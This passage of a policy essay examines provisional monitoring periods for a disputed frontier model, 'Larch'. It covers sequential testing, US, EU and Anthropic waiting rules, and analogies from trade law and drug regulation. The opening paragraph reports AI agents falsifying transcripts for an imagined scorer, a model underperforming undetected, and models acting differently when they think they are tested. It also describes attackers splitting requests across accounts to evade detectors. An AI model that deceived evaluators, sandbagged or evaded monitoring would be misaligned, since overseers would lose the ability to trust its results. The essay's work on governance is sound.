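Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, but they do suggest that what a model believes about its surroundings can affect what it does. Mythos 5 behaved worse because it mistook the real world for a test. A monitoring period can mislead in the opposite way, if a model behaves well because it has recognised that people are testing or watching it. The Hugging Face agents had already adapted to an observer they only imagined, working hard to falsify transcripts that OpenAI's scorer never checked. Neither their behaviour nor Astra's undetected underperformance, which its testers had prompted,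 establishes how often models hold back unprompted. AISI is also still unsure when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

The people using Larch may also hide what they are doing. An attacker can split a job into requests that each look harmless, spread them over several accounts, and run the finished attack on another computer. The maker's detectors then record what looks like ordinary programming, and the victim may never connect the damage with Larch. If the end of the period is public, a patient attacker can wait until it ends on 31 May.

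Waiting longer does not help much with any of these problems. Suppose the institute thinks that, if Larch is above the threshold, there is an even chance it would never cause a visible incident, for one of the reasons above. Then the probability that Larch is above the threshold can never fall below about 18%, however many months pass without a visible incident.

### Testing instead of waiting

The institute can learn faster by trying to make the ability appear. Suppose it designs a test that a Larch above the threshold would pass 80% of the time and a Larch below it would always fail. One failure lowers the probability from 30% to about 8%, a slightly larger drop than the one after 90 days without incidents in the best row of the table. At a rate of one incident in ten months, the institute would have to wait 32 months to learn as much. A second failure would bring the probability below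 2%, but only if Larch could fail the two tests for different reasons. If Larch failed both because the testers' software was poor, the second result would add little.

Some abilities may produce no incidents that reveal them. A model might greatly speed up AI research for months without breaking into anything. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold at the time. METR could not have reached this view by counting incidents; it had access to a private version of the company's report and a large amount of other unpublished data. Even with that access, it did not establish whether the models had crossed the threshold.

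If most of the evidence comes from testing, there is less reason to fix the amount in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential test during the Second World War to reduce the testing of military supplies. Testers review the evidence after every trial and stop as soon as it is strong enough. They divide the probability of the results so far under one hypothesis by their probability under the other. If they accept a 5% risk of each kind of error, they stop when this ratio reaches 19 or falls to 1/19.

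For Larch, the two sides might agree that a model above the threshold would break into 60% of well-defended systems of a certain kind, and a model below it into 20%. The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by three (60/20) and each failure halves it (40/80). Three successes in a row bring it to 27, and the institute can stop and call Larch above the threshold. Five failures in a row bring it to 1/32, which settles the dispute in the maker's favor. A test of fixed size with the same error rates needs 17 systems, and Wald's test needs about half as many on average.

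Checking after every trial would be improper in an ordinary fixed test, because people who stop when they like the result will be wrong more often than their stated error rate. Wald's limits account for repeated checks. Under a fixed 90-day period, by contrast, vetted customers would keep using Larch until 30 May even if it had broken into the first three systems in the first week of March.

Applying the same limits to waiting shows how slow it is. If telling incidents occurred once a month and half were noticed, the ratio would fall to 1/19 only after 177 days with none noticed. If they occurred once every ten months, it would take almost five years.

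Wald's test has its own difficulties. The two sides have to agree on the 60% and the 20% before they start, so they have to define "many" systems, and that definition may be what they disagree about. If Larch can break into 40% of systems, neither figure describes it, and the test is about equally likely to favor either one. The trials also have to be independent, so an agent must not learn from one system how to attack the next. Most sequential tests end early, but they have no maximum length, so Larch's maker and the institute would still have to agree on a final day.

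## Length and end of the period

Any way of settling Larch's classification needs a final day, even a sequential test. The 90 days in the example are invented. Real measures have used periods of 14 days, 30 days and six months. They also differ in when the period starts and what happens when it ends, which can matter more than its length.

### Thirty days in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to build classified cyber benchmarks, set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have reached that level. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model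 it is still building would be covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, and some in the industry reportedly wanted 14.

The order provides for access but imposes no interim conditions and requires no regular reports. It has no rule for what happens if the government is still worried on the thirtieth day, and it rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence or permit. The order therefore does not prevent a developer from releasing its model on day 31 or from declining to take part at all. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to participate, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

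The 30 days apply to any covered model, whether or not anybody disputes its status. A dispute like Larch's would come up earlier, when the developer asks whether its model is covered, and the order sets no deadline for the answer. If Larch's maker asked on 1 March and the NSA took until May to reply, the 30 days would not have begun by April, and nothing in the order would stop the maker from releasing Larch that month.

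The agencies' framework may deal with some of this, but outsiders can't check. The agencies had until 1 August to write it, and the administration had still not released it by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI and the government had to improvise a review before the framework existed. By late June, OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked the company to release the model only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

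OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a limited preview to around 20 companies. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) gives the company's milder account, in which it supplied names and the government gave feedback. A company left off the list would have had trouble finding out whether OpenAI or the government had turned it down.

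It isn't clear that anyone disputed the model's classification. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* put Sol, the strongest of the three versions, below the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmarks can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for the phased release. The government cited security concerns but did not publish a classification of its own.

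Much of the testing concerned the safeguards. OpenAI had already spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run AI models) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, and it planned another two weeks of attacks by human testers before the full launch. It wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still finish their normal work. Those were sensible checks before a release, but a sceptical official could not have used them to determine whether Sol was above the threshold. The Commerce Department's testing centre also examined the model and may have addressed that question.

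The administration approved the release on 7 July, after the centre's tests and further meetings with the company, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released all three versions to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* quotes Altman as saying the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. He did not list the changes in the remarks Axios reported, so the public can't tell whether the extra time made the model safer.

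In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) argues that the case left undefined when the clock starts, what justifies an extension, and what happens when time runs out. The dates support her. The order counts its 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which happened on 26 June. The government had already been looking at the model for about a month, so on that reading it had used up its time before the release to partners, and the next 13 days had no basis in the order. If the clock started with that release instead, it would have run until 26 July, and the government finished 19 days early. Either way, the government had access to the model about six weeks before the public did.

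Nobody had said publicly what would happen if the centre found something alarming on 6 July. OpenAI understood that the government supported a wider release unless the tests raised concerns, but neither side had specified what would count as a concern or how long one could delay the launch. De Mooy, a policy consultant, thinks that companies went along with such requests because resisting would probably have hurt them more than complying. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step towards wider availability and did not want the process to become the long-term default.

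### Six months in the European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. The provider can contest the classification in that notice by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must substantiate the argument. If the Commission is not convinced, the model keeps the classification. The article sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

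The Commission can also designate a model itself, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the decision, and must give detailed, objective reasons that have arisen in that time. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Throughout this time, the provider has the duties that come with systemic risk. It must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. Article 52 does not suspend these duties while the Commission considers the provider's arguments or during the six months.

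This is provisional classification with no expiry. It is easier to defend because the provider can keep selling the model in the meantime, and because systemic risk is a much broader category than a critical threshold for cyberattacks. But the six-month wait to request reassessment makes mistakes slow to correct. If the Commission designated Larch on 1 March and a thorough test in April showed that the designation was wrong, the provider would have no right to ask for a reassessment until 1 September.

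The Commission's draft regulation of March 2026 on evaluating such models also set no length for an evaluation. A provider waiting for the Commission's own tests to clear its model could not have learned from the draft when the tests would end.

### Fourteen days at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic committed to a much shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), as part of a plan to slow the use of AI to build better AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment in full, along with Amodei's proposal for a similar law. Under that law, the wait would start at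 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

Amodei presents the 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen it over time. He argues that even so short a wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Safety work is exempt from Anthropic's wait, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the same exemption in the proposed law.

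The rule has a clear advantage over Larch's monitoring period because it applies to every frontier model, so nobody has to show that a model is dangerous, or even doubtful, before the wait begins. But the commitment does not require anyone to learn anything during the 14 days or decide anything at the end, so a model that looks worrying on day 13 is still allowed to start work on its successor on day 15.

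Häggström, a Swedish statistician, calls the offer inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control of its AI, and calculates that six waits of 14 days would delay this by 84 days. He makes clear that the six generations are a guess. He wants the company to stop altogether, so he would probably object to 30 days as well. But his arithmetic does show that the main effect of a wait like this is delay, and how much good that does depends on how people use the time.

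Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a programmer who is generally scornful of Anthropic, makes a more practical complaint. Amodei's essay names nobody who will check the 14 days or record which jobs used the new model, and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. The start date has the same problem, because only Anthropic knows when it has finished training a model. Larch's period starts with a written finding that both sides have, so the start date is harder to dispute later.

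Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) similarly proposed making the end of a pause depend on safety, but for several developers at once. If one of them found dangerous capabilities in a model, all would pause related work and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

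Ending the period when a condition is met works well for safeguards, because the developer can keep improving them until they pass, but it works badly for a dispute about capability. Larch's period would end only when Larch is shown to be below the threshold, which is what the two sides can't agree on, so a final date is needed too. The period can end as soon as a sequential test reaches one of its limits, and on 30 May at the latest.

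### How long the evidence takes

A sensible end date depends on how long it takes to collect evidence that could settle the dispute. It also depends on how fast AI is advancing, because evidence about a model loses value as newer models replace it.

METR's time horizon roughly measures that speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the horizon's doubling time at roughly four months, or about 122 days. At that rate, the horizon of the best models grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/122) in *t* days, which is about 1.2 in 30 days, 1.7 in 90 days and 2.8 in six months. The table applies the formula to evidence from earlier cases.

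| Evidence | Time it took | Growth in task horizons meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's successful runs against a browser and an operating system | up to 53 hours | 1.0 times |
| The GPT-5.6 preview | 13 days | 1.1 times |
| OpenAI's decision on Astra | 25 days | 1.2 times |
| METR's assessment of research at Anthropic | 78 days | 1.6 times |
| The laboratory trial with novices, from first session to publication | 237 days | 3.8 times |

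Thirty days were enough for Astra because OpenAI already had the staff, the targets and the model. An outside institute starting from nothing on 1 March would need part of that time to get access and build its tests. For a dispute about how much more Larch could do with better tools, 90 days is more realistic, since testers need several rounds of building a scaffold, seeing where it fails and trying again. The trial with novices would take longer than any period governments or companies have used. If the dispute is only about what "many" means, the right length is a few days, because there is no new evidence to collect.

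The growth factors assume that the trend continues and that METR's measure still works for the strongest models, which is doubtful. The trend could also steepen, as METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic suggests. If horizons doubled every two months, they would grow by a factor of 2.8 in 90 days instead of 1.7.

These figures describe the newest models. Larch doesn't change during the period, so it falls behind them. A 90-day period for GPT-5.6 starting on 26 June would have ended on 24 September. By then OpenAI had begun releasing Astra, which it had classified as Critical, and had released GPT-6 Sol two days earlier. The decision would still have been useful to people using GPT-5.6, and a finding that it was above the threshold would have been a strong reason to suspect its successors were too. But if it was found to be below, officials would have learned little about the models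 customers were moving to.

Competitors also limit how long restrictions can help. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports Amodei's view that American developers seldom lead one another by more than a few months, or lead Chinese developers by more than six to twelve months. He was arguing that a six-week delay is a real sacrifice, so he had a reason to make the leads sound short. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and nobody can impose interim conditions on their use.

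Suppose Larch is released on 1 March and an open-weight model with the same abilities appears six months later. From 1 September, limits on Larch would hinder its customers but very few attackers, because attackers could use the open-weight model instead. The monitoring period and any extensions should therefore end well before then. A 90-day period takes up about half of the six months, and one extension of the same length would take up nearly all the rest. A twelve-month lag would allow a longer period or more extensions.

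The shortest period isn't necessarily best. In the months before an open-weight equivalent appears, defenders can use Larch to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. A longer period does little to hinder them if vetted defenders have access throughout, but if the interim conditions shut them out, they lose some of their lead with every extra week.

### When nobody has decided

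On 30 May, Larch has broken into six of the twenty well-defended systems, and the two sides still disagree about whether six is "many". The expiry rule determines what happens on 31 May. It also affects how everyone behaves in April, because they can see which side a late decision would benefit.

Under the first rule, the interim conditions lapse and Larch goes on general sale. De Mooy favours this. She wants a maximum length with release as the default, and a government that still wanted to restrict a model after that would have to name its legal authority and give its reasons. Her rule prevents officials from blocking a model by never finishing the review, which is a real danger when the testing agency is small and has no permanent head. But it gives Larch's maker a reason to delay. The maker could send the logs late, argue about their format, and challenge the institute's methods until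 the period ends. The rule is also risky if the maker plans to publish Larch's weights, because published weights can't be taken back if the institute turns out to have been right.

Under the second rule, the interim conditions stay in place until somebody decides. Vetted customers keep access to Larch and everyone else waits. The maker is losing sales, so it has every reason to hurry, while the institute can take as long as it likes. Article 52 leaves providers in much the same position. The maker's rivals benefit from the delay and would have an interest in raising new doubts about Larch. The rule does little harm in the first weeks, but the harm grows as newer models arrive.

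The third rule is automatic restriction. On 31 May the maker has to withdraw Larch from everyone, including its vetted customers, until there is a decision. This puts even more pressure on the maker to cooperate, but it also lets anyone who wants Larch off the market get their way by preventing a decision. Customers who had nothing to do with the delay would suffer much of the harm. De Mooy describes how Anthropic's customers discovered during its shutdown in summer 2026 that a government decision could cut off a critical supplier without warning. With automatic restriction, customers would at least know the date in advance. The rule makes most sense when the maker has withheld evidence, or when the evidence got much worse during the period and nobody has acted on it.

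The weakness of all three rules is that they penalise one side regardless of who caused the delay. Pausing the period while the institute waits for documents fixes part of this. If the institute asks for logs on 10 May and the maker sends them on 22 May, the period could end 12 days later than planned, on 11 June, so the maker gains nothing by being slow. The institute could abuse this by asking for ever more documents, so on 1 March the two sides should agree what it may ask for and how many days the period can be paused in total.

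The monitoring period should also not start until the institute can do its work. If the institute waits 19 days for a version of Larch without safeguards, it loses more than a fifth of a 90-day period.

The institute may also have received everything it asked for and still not have decided. Releasing Larch at once would then be hard to justify if the threshold concerns attacks that could do lasting damage, but continuing the limits indefinitely would reward the institute for delay. A reasonable compromise is to keep the limits for another 14 days and pass the decision to a named official or panel outside the institute, with release as the default if they don't decide either. For an ability that could kill thousands of people, a government might reasonably choose to continue the limits even then, but it should say so on 1 March.

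### Extensions

The monitoring period is worth extending only if the extension will produce evidence that somebody needs. Good reasons include a half-finished test with a firm completion date, or a new scaffold, built in the last week of May, that makes Larch perform much better. The absence of incidents is a poor reason, because a second period without incidents would barely change the institute's view of Larch.

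Changes to the model need a rule as well. If the maker updates Larch in May, the institute's results from March may no longer describe it. The simplest rule is that the old version keeps its end date and the new version gets its own period if anyone disputes its capabilities. Otherwise, the maker could keep the dispute open for as long as it wanted by making small updates, or the institute could use each update as a reason to restart the period.

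Any extension should have a time limit, and one extension of at most 30 days seems enough for Larch. It would move the end of the period from 30 May to 29 June at the latest, still two months before the open-weight equivalent in the example. De Mooy wants annual public statistics on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. These would also show whether extensions had become routine.

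### The list of outcomes

De Mooy proposes that every review should end in one of five decisions:

- release the model;
- release it with conditions;
- allow only limited deployment;
- delay it for a bounded time while someone collects more evidence;
- restrict it under a legal authority that the government identifies.

Each restriction would come with written reasons citing published standards. The developer would have a defined way to get it lifted and could appeal to a different authority.

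The list helps mainly because it doesn't include "still under review". An official who is unsure about Larch would have to choose the option that best fits the doubt, which might well be limited deployment, and defend it. In the GPT-5.6 case, which had no such list, the administration cleared the model, but nobody published the changes OpenAI made, so outsiders can't tell whether the release came with conditions.

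Written reasons are particularly useful when the dispute is about what the threshold means. If the institute writes that six systems out of twenty is "many" because all six run on software that hospitals use, the maker knows what to challenge. The next developer whose model breaks into five systems can also roughly predict how the institute will judge it. If the institute says only that Larch is above the threshold, the same dispute will recur with the next model.

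As with the fortnightly reports, officials have good reason to keep some of this secret. De Mooy accepts narrow redactions for national security and points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds with secret methods of assessment. A harder problem is that officials can satisfy a duty to give reasons with a paragraph of standard phrases. The best protection is probably an appeal to someone who can see the unredacted evidence, though this takes more time.

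The fifth option depends on legal authority the government may not have. Executive Order 14409 creates no power to restrict a model, so the government would have to find it elsewhere, for example in export controls. If it has none, under De Mooy's default the model goes on sale however worried officials are. She would presumably answer that Congress should then pass a law, which is fair, but Congress is unlikely to do so before 30 May.

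The option to delay could also let officials avoid the other four options indefinitely, so they should be able to use it only once. If the institute chooses it for Larch on 30 May, it would have to choose one of the other four by 29 June.

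## Provisional monitoring in other fields

Trade officials and medicines regulators have acted on incomplete evidence for decades. World trade law lets a country restrict imports provisionally if it also looks for the missing evidence. The European Union puts a symbol on new medicines to encourage doctors and patients to report side effects. The United States lets companies sell some drugs before proving that patients benefit, as long as they run the trials afterwards. Judges, regulators and auditors have examined all three arrangements, so more is known about how they work in practice than about any AI monitoring period.

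### Four conditions in trade law

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed not to maintain measures for human, animal or plant health "without sufficient scientific evidence". Article 5.7 of the agreement on such measures, known as the SPS Agreement, makes an exception for provisional ones. In February 1999 the WTO Appellate Body, which then heard appeals in trade disputes, drew four conditions from it:

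1. the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient;
2. the country bases its measure on the pertinent information available;
3. the country seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk;
4. the country reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A measure has to meet all four requirements. The first two apply when the measure is adopted and the other two for as long as it is kept, so a restriction that was lawful at first can become unlawful if nobody studies the risk further.

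Japan required exporters of apples, cherries, nectarines and walnuts to test their quarantine treatment for a pest separately on each variety. The United States challenged the rule, and Japan replied that a provisional measure had to meet only the first two conditions. The Appellate Body disagreed and found that Japan had not met the third and fourth. The only reason for the rule was that the treatment might work differently on different varieties, and the information Japan had collected did not address this. A country does not have to obtain any particular result, but the information it seeks has to be relevant to the risk.

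The Appellate Body set no fixed period for the review, because a reasonable period depends on the measure and on how hard the missing information is to get. Japan had been under a duty to review for about four years, since 1 January 1995, and the panel that first heard the case thought the information would be relatively easy to collect. Weighing these factors is a sensible way to set a time limit, but Japan learned the limit only after missing it. Larch's maker and the institute can weigh the same factors on 1 March and record the deadline then.

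Dr Ducom, one of the panel's scientific advisers, noted that varieties had differed in several tests, but that each time a confirmatory test had found the treatment effective enough. He thought the United States' wish to extend that result to every variety was no more scientific than Japan's assertion of the opposite. He regretted that nobody had set up a research programme to find out.

The United States also proposed a lighter rule, testing once for each kind of fruit. To win on that point, it had to show that the alternative was feasible, was much less restrictive, and gave Japan the level of protection Japan had chosen. The panel accepted the first two but was not convinced of the third. A similar three-part test would suit disputes about interim conditions. If Larch's maker wanted to vet customers instead of halting all use, it would have to show that vetting gave the public the level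 of protection the institute required.

Japan also lost its argument that it did not need to publish the testing requirement because the guide containing it was not legally enforceable. The Appellate Body held that the duty to publish covers informal instruments if they apply generally and are similar in character to laws or decrees. The White House's request to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 was also informal, but it concerned only one company, so a similar rule would not have required its publication.

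A later case, about Japanese restrictions on apples, was decided on the first condition. The Appellate Body ruled that evidence is insufficient only if it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk. Japan lost because there was enough evidence for an assessment, and it pointed to a negligible risk. The precautionary principle holds that governments may act against a serious risk before they have proof of it. Prevost (2005), who thinks the ruling may be a landmark, argues that such cases have confined the principle's role in this agreement almost entirely to Article 5.7. She calls the article's requirements "rigorous, yet realistic". Japan's two defeats show that the requirements are rigorous, but not how realistic they are.

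Larch's monitoring period would probably meet all four conditions in March if the dispute were about elicitation, because the two sides would be building new tests. It would fail the first if they agreed that Larch can break into six of twenty systems and disagreed only about whether six is "many". Anthropic's 14-day wait would fail the third because it doesn't require anyone to learn anything. But conditions like these restrain a government only if somebody can bring a case. The United States brought one against Japan, but a developer that objected to a restriction by its own government would have to rely on the national courts.

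### The black triangle

A new medicine is tested on a limited number of patients before it reaches the market, so some of its side effects may still be unknown. Since 2013 the EU has therefore kept a list of medicines under "additional monitoring". The package leaflet of a listed medicine carries an inverted black triangle and a sentence asking people to report side effects. The European Commission's *The national and European Medicines Agency experience regarding the list of medicines* (2019) describes how the scheme works and what evaluations of it found.

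The list includes every medicine with a new active substance, every new biological medicine, and medicines whose approval is conditional or whose makers must carry out a further safety study. A medicine listed only because it is new comes off after five years. The others stay on until they have met the conditions that put them there. The triangle does not restrict sales, so this is enhanced reporting without interim conditions.

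The European Medicines Agency (EMA) tested whether the triangle increased the number of side-effect reports. It selected 11 medicines for which it received at least ten reports a month, and compared the trend in reports over the 12 months before listing with the trend over the 12 months after.

| Reason for listing | Medicines | Trend rose significantly | No significant change | Trend fell significantly |
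|---|---|---|---|---|
| New active substance | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Required safety study | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If the agency used the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about one significant change in 20 medicines. The study found five in 11, so something was changing how often people reported side effects. But the changes went in both directions, and the study had no comparison group of unlisted medicines, which might have shown how much the triangle contributed. The agency warned that the sample was small and that it could not account for other influences that changed over time. It saw some evidence of an increase in reporting for new substances and none for medicines with a required safety study.

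The agency also looked at safety signals, which are new pieces of information suggesting that a medicine may cause harm. Regulators assessed 269 signals between April 2013 and December 2016, and 58 concerned only substances in listed medicines. Four of those 58 (7%) led to a full safety review, compared with two (1%) of the signals about unlisted medicines. Six reviews are too few to support a conclusion. New medicines may also have more undiscovered problems than old ones, whether or not they carry a triangle.

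In a public survey with 2,918 responses, 88% of respondents said they would definitely or probably report a side effect from a medicine marked with the triangle. Of the 227 who had reported one, only 37% said the triangle had influenced them. People who answer a survey about side effects are probably more willing than most to report them, but even among them, just over half had seen the triangle before, and the agency judged that 36% understood it. The most common misunderstandings were that it signalled a safety concern or a lack of safety data. One national authority had signs that some patients avoided medicines with the symbol.

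A public list of disputed models could cause the same confusion. Customers might hear that Larch was under monitoring and conclude that somebody had found it dangerous. The maker would then have a commercial reason to keep any dispute quiet, which would make the institute's job harder. A plain statement of what the two sides disagree about might help, but many people misread the triangle even though the leaflets explained it.

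The list also grew from 105 medicines in April 2013 to 2,099 in December 2016. About 88% of the medicines on the later list were there because regulators had ordered a safety study, often for an old substance sold in many products. The authorities listed products rather than substances, so one medicine could carry the triangle while another with the same ingredient did not. The EU's committee on medicine safety heard that some patients assumed the one without the triangle was safer. The committee suggested listing substances instead, or no longer listing medicines because of a required study.

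AI models have a similar problem because many companies sell products built on the same model. If monitoring applied to one hospital tool that used Larch but not to another, attackers could move to the second, and hospitals might wrongly think the second was safer. The monitoring period should therefore cover the underlying model wherever it runs. Monitoring periods should also remain rare, because a list of nearly every new model would not help the institute much in deciding where to send its few specialists.

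Many national authorities would have had difficulty noticing any extra reports. According to the Commission, 60% of member states did not separately identify reports about listed medicines. EMA (2019), in its joint report with the member states, adds that only a few had set up automatic tracking. The scheme took little staff time. Of the 26 national authorities that answered a survey, 20 said it had increased their workload, but their estimates of the increase ranged from a fiftieth of a full-time job to one whole job.

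In 2019 the European Commission concluded that the evidence did not show whether additional monitoring worked, and asked the authorities to keep collecting data. In 2023 it proposed abolishing the scheme, according to the consumer organisation BEUC's *Recommendations for improving access to medicines in Europe* (2023). BEUC objects that weak evidence of an effect on reporting does not justify abolition, because regulators had neither improved the symbol nor done enough to explain it. This objection is fair, since a scheme that most people misunderstand shows little about how well a better one could work. But the regulators doubted in their joint report that even a larger and longer study could prove an effect, because many other things influence reporting.

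The scheme is still in use. In July 2026, EMA added eight medicines to its *List of medicines under additional monitoring* and removed five. It removed the five on the grounds that five years had passed since their authorisation, though it did so a few months early. The EU's wider reform of medicines law should apply from late 2028, according to *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a set of slides from DG SANTE, the Commission's health department. The slides do not mention additional monitoring.

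A government that wants to know whether monitoring periods for AI work should therefore decide how to measure them before it starts. Counting reports would be a poor measure, because Larch's maker sends six whatever happens. It would be better to measure the share of disputes decided by the final day and how often later evidence overturned those decisions. Even these measures may not show whether monitoring works, because there will be few disputed models and a government is unlikely to leave half of them unmonitored for comparison.

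### Drugs approved before the proof

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had an accelerated approval pathway for certain drugs that treat serious or life-threatening diseases and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. The FDA can then require confirmatory trials to check the prediction. The company and the agency agree on a completion date for the trials, and patients can usually take the drug in the meantime.

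The inspector general of the US health department examined the accelerated approval pathway because the FDA had used it in 2021 to approve aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, published in 2022, covers all 278 applications that the FDA's drug centre had approved this way by the end of 2021. Of these, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late.

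A third of the applications with unfinished trials were late, and these late applications make up an eighth of all 278. Neither fraction is the overall rate of delay, because some completed trials may also have finished late and many unfinished ones were not yet due.

Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs behind the 35 applications with late trials. Some of that money may have paid for effective treatment, but nobody had confirmed that the drugs worked. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn 13% of all the applications since 1992, and half of those withdrawals had happened since January 2021. This suggests withdrawals became much more common once the pathway came under scrutiny, though the figures don't show why.

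The FDA can withdraw an approval if a trial fails, but the approval doesn't lapse automatically when a trial is late. Researchers who studied the timing of these trials wrote that "drug manufacturers face few consequences for delays", according to HCPLive. A company may have good reasons for being late, such as trouble finding volunteers. But it also keeps earning money from the drug until the trial ends, and a bad result could stop the sales.

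The Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2023 gave the FDA more authority to ensure that a confirmatory trial is under way before it approves the drug, and clarified the procedure for withdrawing approvals. It also requires companies to report on their progress every six months, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The same researchers said it was not yet clear whether these changes would reduce delays.

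Some evidence already supports starting confirmatory trials earlier. FDA data on cancer drugs show that accelerated approvals became full approvals nearly two years sooner if the confirmatory trial was under way when the FDA granted accelerated approval, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Says Confirmatory Trials Should Start Before Accelerated Approval*. The comparison may overstate the benefit of starting early, because companies with plenty of money and confidence in their drug are more likely to do so. Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's work on cancer, worried about companies short of funds that want to "get their foot in the door" with a small study.

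Regulators can also weaken the bargain. A later review, HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, examined 24 drugs and found that the FDA had approved three of them despite concerns from its own reviewers, its advisory committees or both. For two of those three, the FDA had considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan. Two of the three drugs are now off the market, and the confirmatory trial for the third is late.

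Changing the analysis after seeing the results is also a danger when assessing Larch. If Larch breaks into six of the twenty agreed systems, its maker could point out that only two of the six were fully up to date, while the institute could add a system from an earlier test that makes the result look worse. Either might be right, but they should still report the result under the original plan first and label the rest as later analysis.

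### What carries over to AI

Trade law and accelerated approval favour opposite sides while the evidence is missing. The evidence was late in both cases, and in the meantime Japan's restriction stayed in force and the American drugs stayed on sale. Each time, the party responsible for collecting the evidence benefited from the existing situation. That should influence who tests Larch as well as which expiry rule applies. If the interim conditions suit the maker, the institute should run the decisive tests, and if they suit the institute, the maker should be able to run the tests itself in front of a neutral observer.

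Experience with the pathway also suggests preparing to collect evidence before the monitoring period starts. The institute could keep a set of well-defended test systems ready and agree terms of access with developers in advance, so that the first test of Larch begins in the first week of March.

The EU's drugs agency (EUDA) combines quick reports with complete ones. Member states send it rapid reports when a new psychoactive substance, such as a synthetic opioid outside the UN's drug conventions, appears or harms somebody. They also send yearly totals for seizures and poisonings, according to EUDA's *The EU Early Warning System on new psychoactive substances (NPS)*. Larch's maker could similarly report a near miss at once and leave the counts of sessions and blocked requests for the fortnightly report.

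The biggest difference between medicines and AI models is that a medicine does not gain abilities after approval. Doctors may discover a side effect or a new use, but the drug itself stays the same. Drug interactions are the closest parallel to the way a scaffold changes a model, since two medicines together can do something that neither does alone. But interactions are mostly accidental and doctors can warn patients about known ones, whereas people build scaffolds on purpose and attackers keep effective ones secret. The results of a confirmatory trial that finishes four years late still apply to the same drug, but a test of Larch goes out of date as tools improve.

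Time limits from medicine are also too long for AI models. A new medicine keeps its triangle for up to five years, and AI models' time horizons would double 15 times in that period at the four-month doubling time used earlier for METR's measurements. The agency's analysis needed at least ten reports a month for each medicine, and revealing incidents with AI models are far too rare for that kind of analysis.

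Regulators can remove a medicine from the market more reliably than they can remove an AI model. The FDA has the legal power to withdraw an approval, and existing packets run out or expire. A model that runs only on its maker's servers is technically even easier to withdraw, since the maker can cut off every customer in a day, but the government may have no power to order this. If a model's weights have been published, even an order to withdraw it would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

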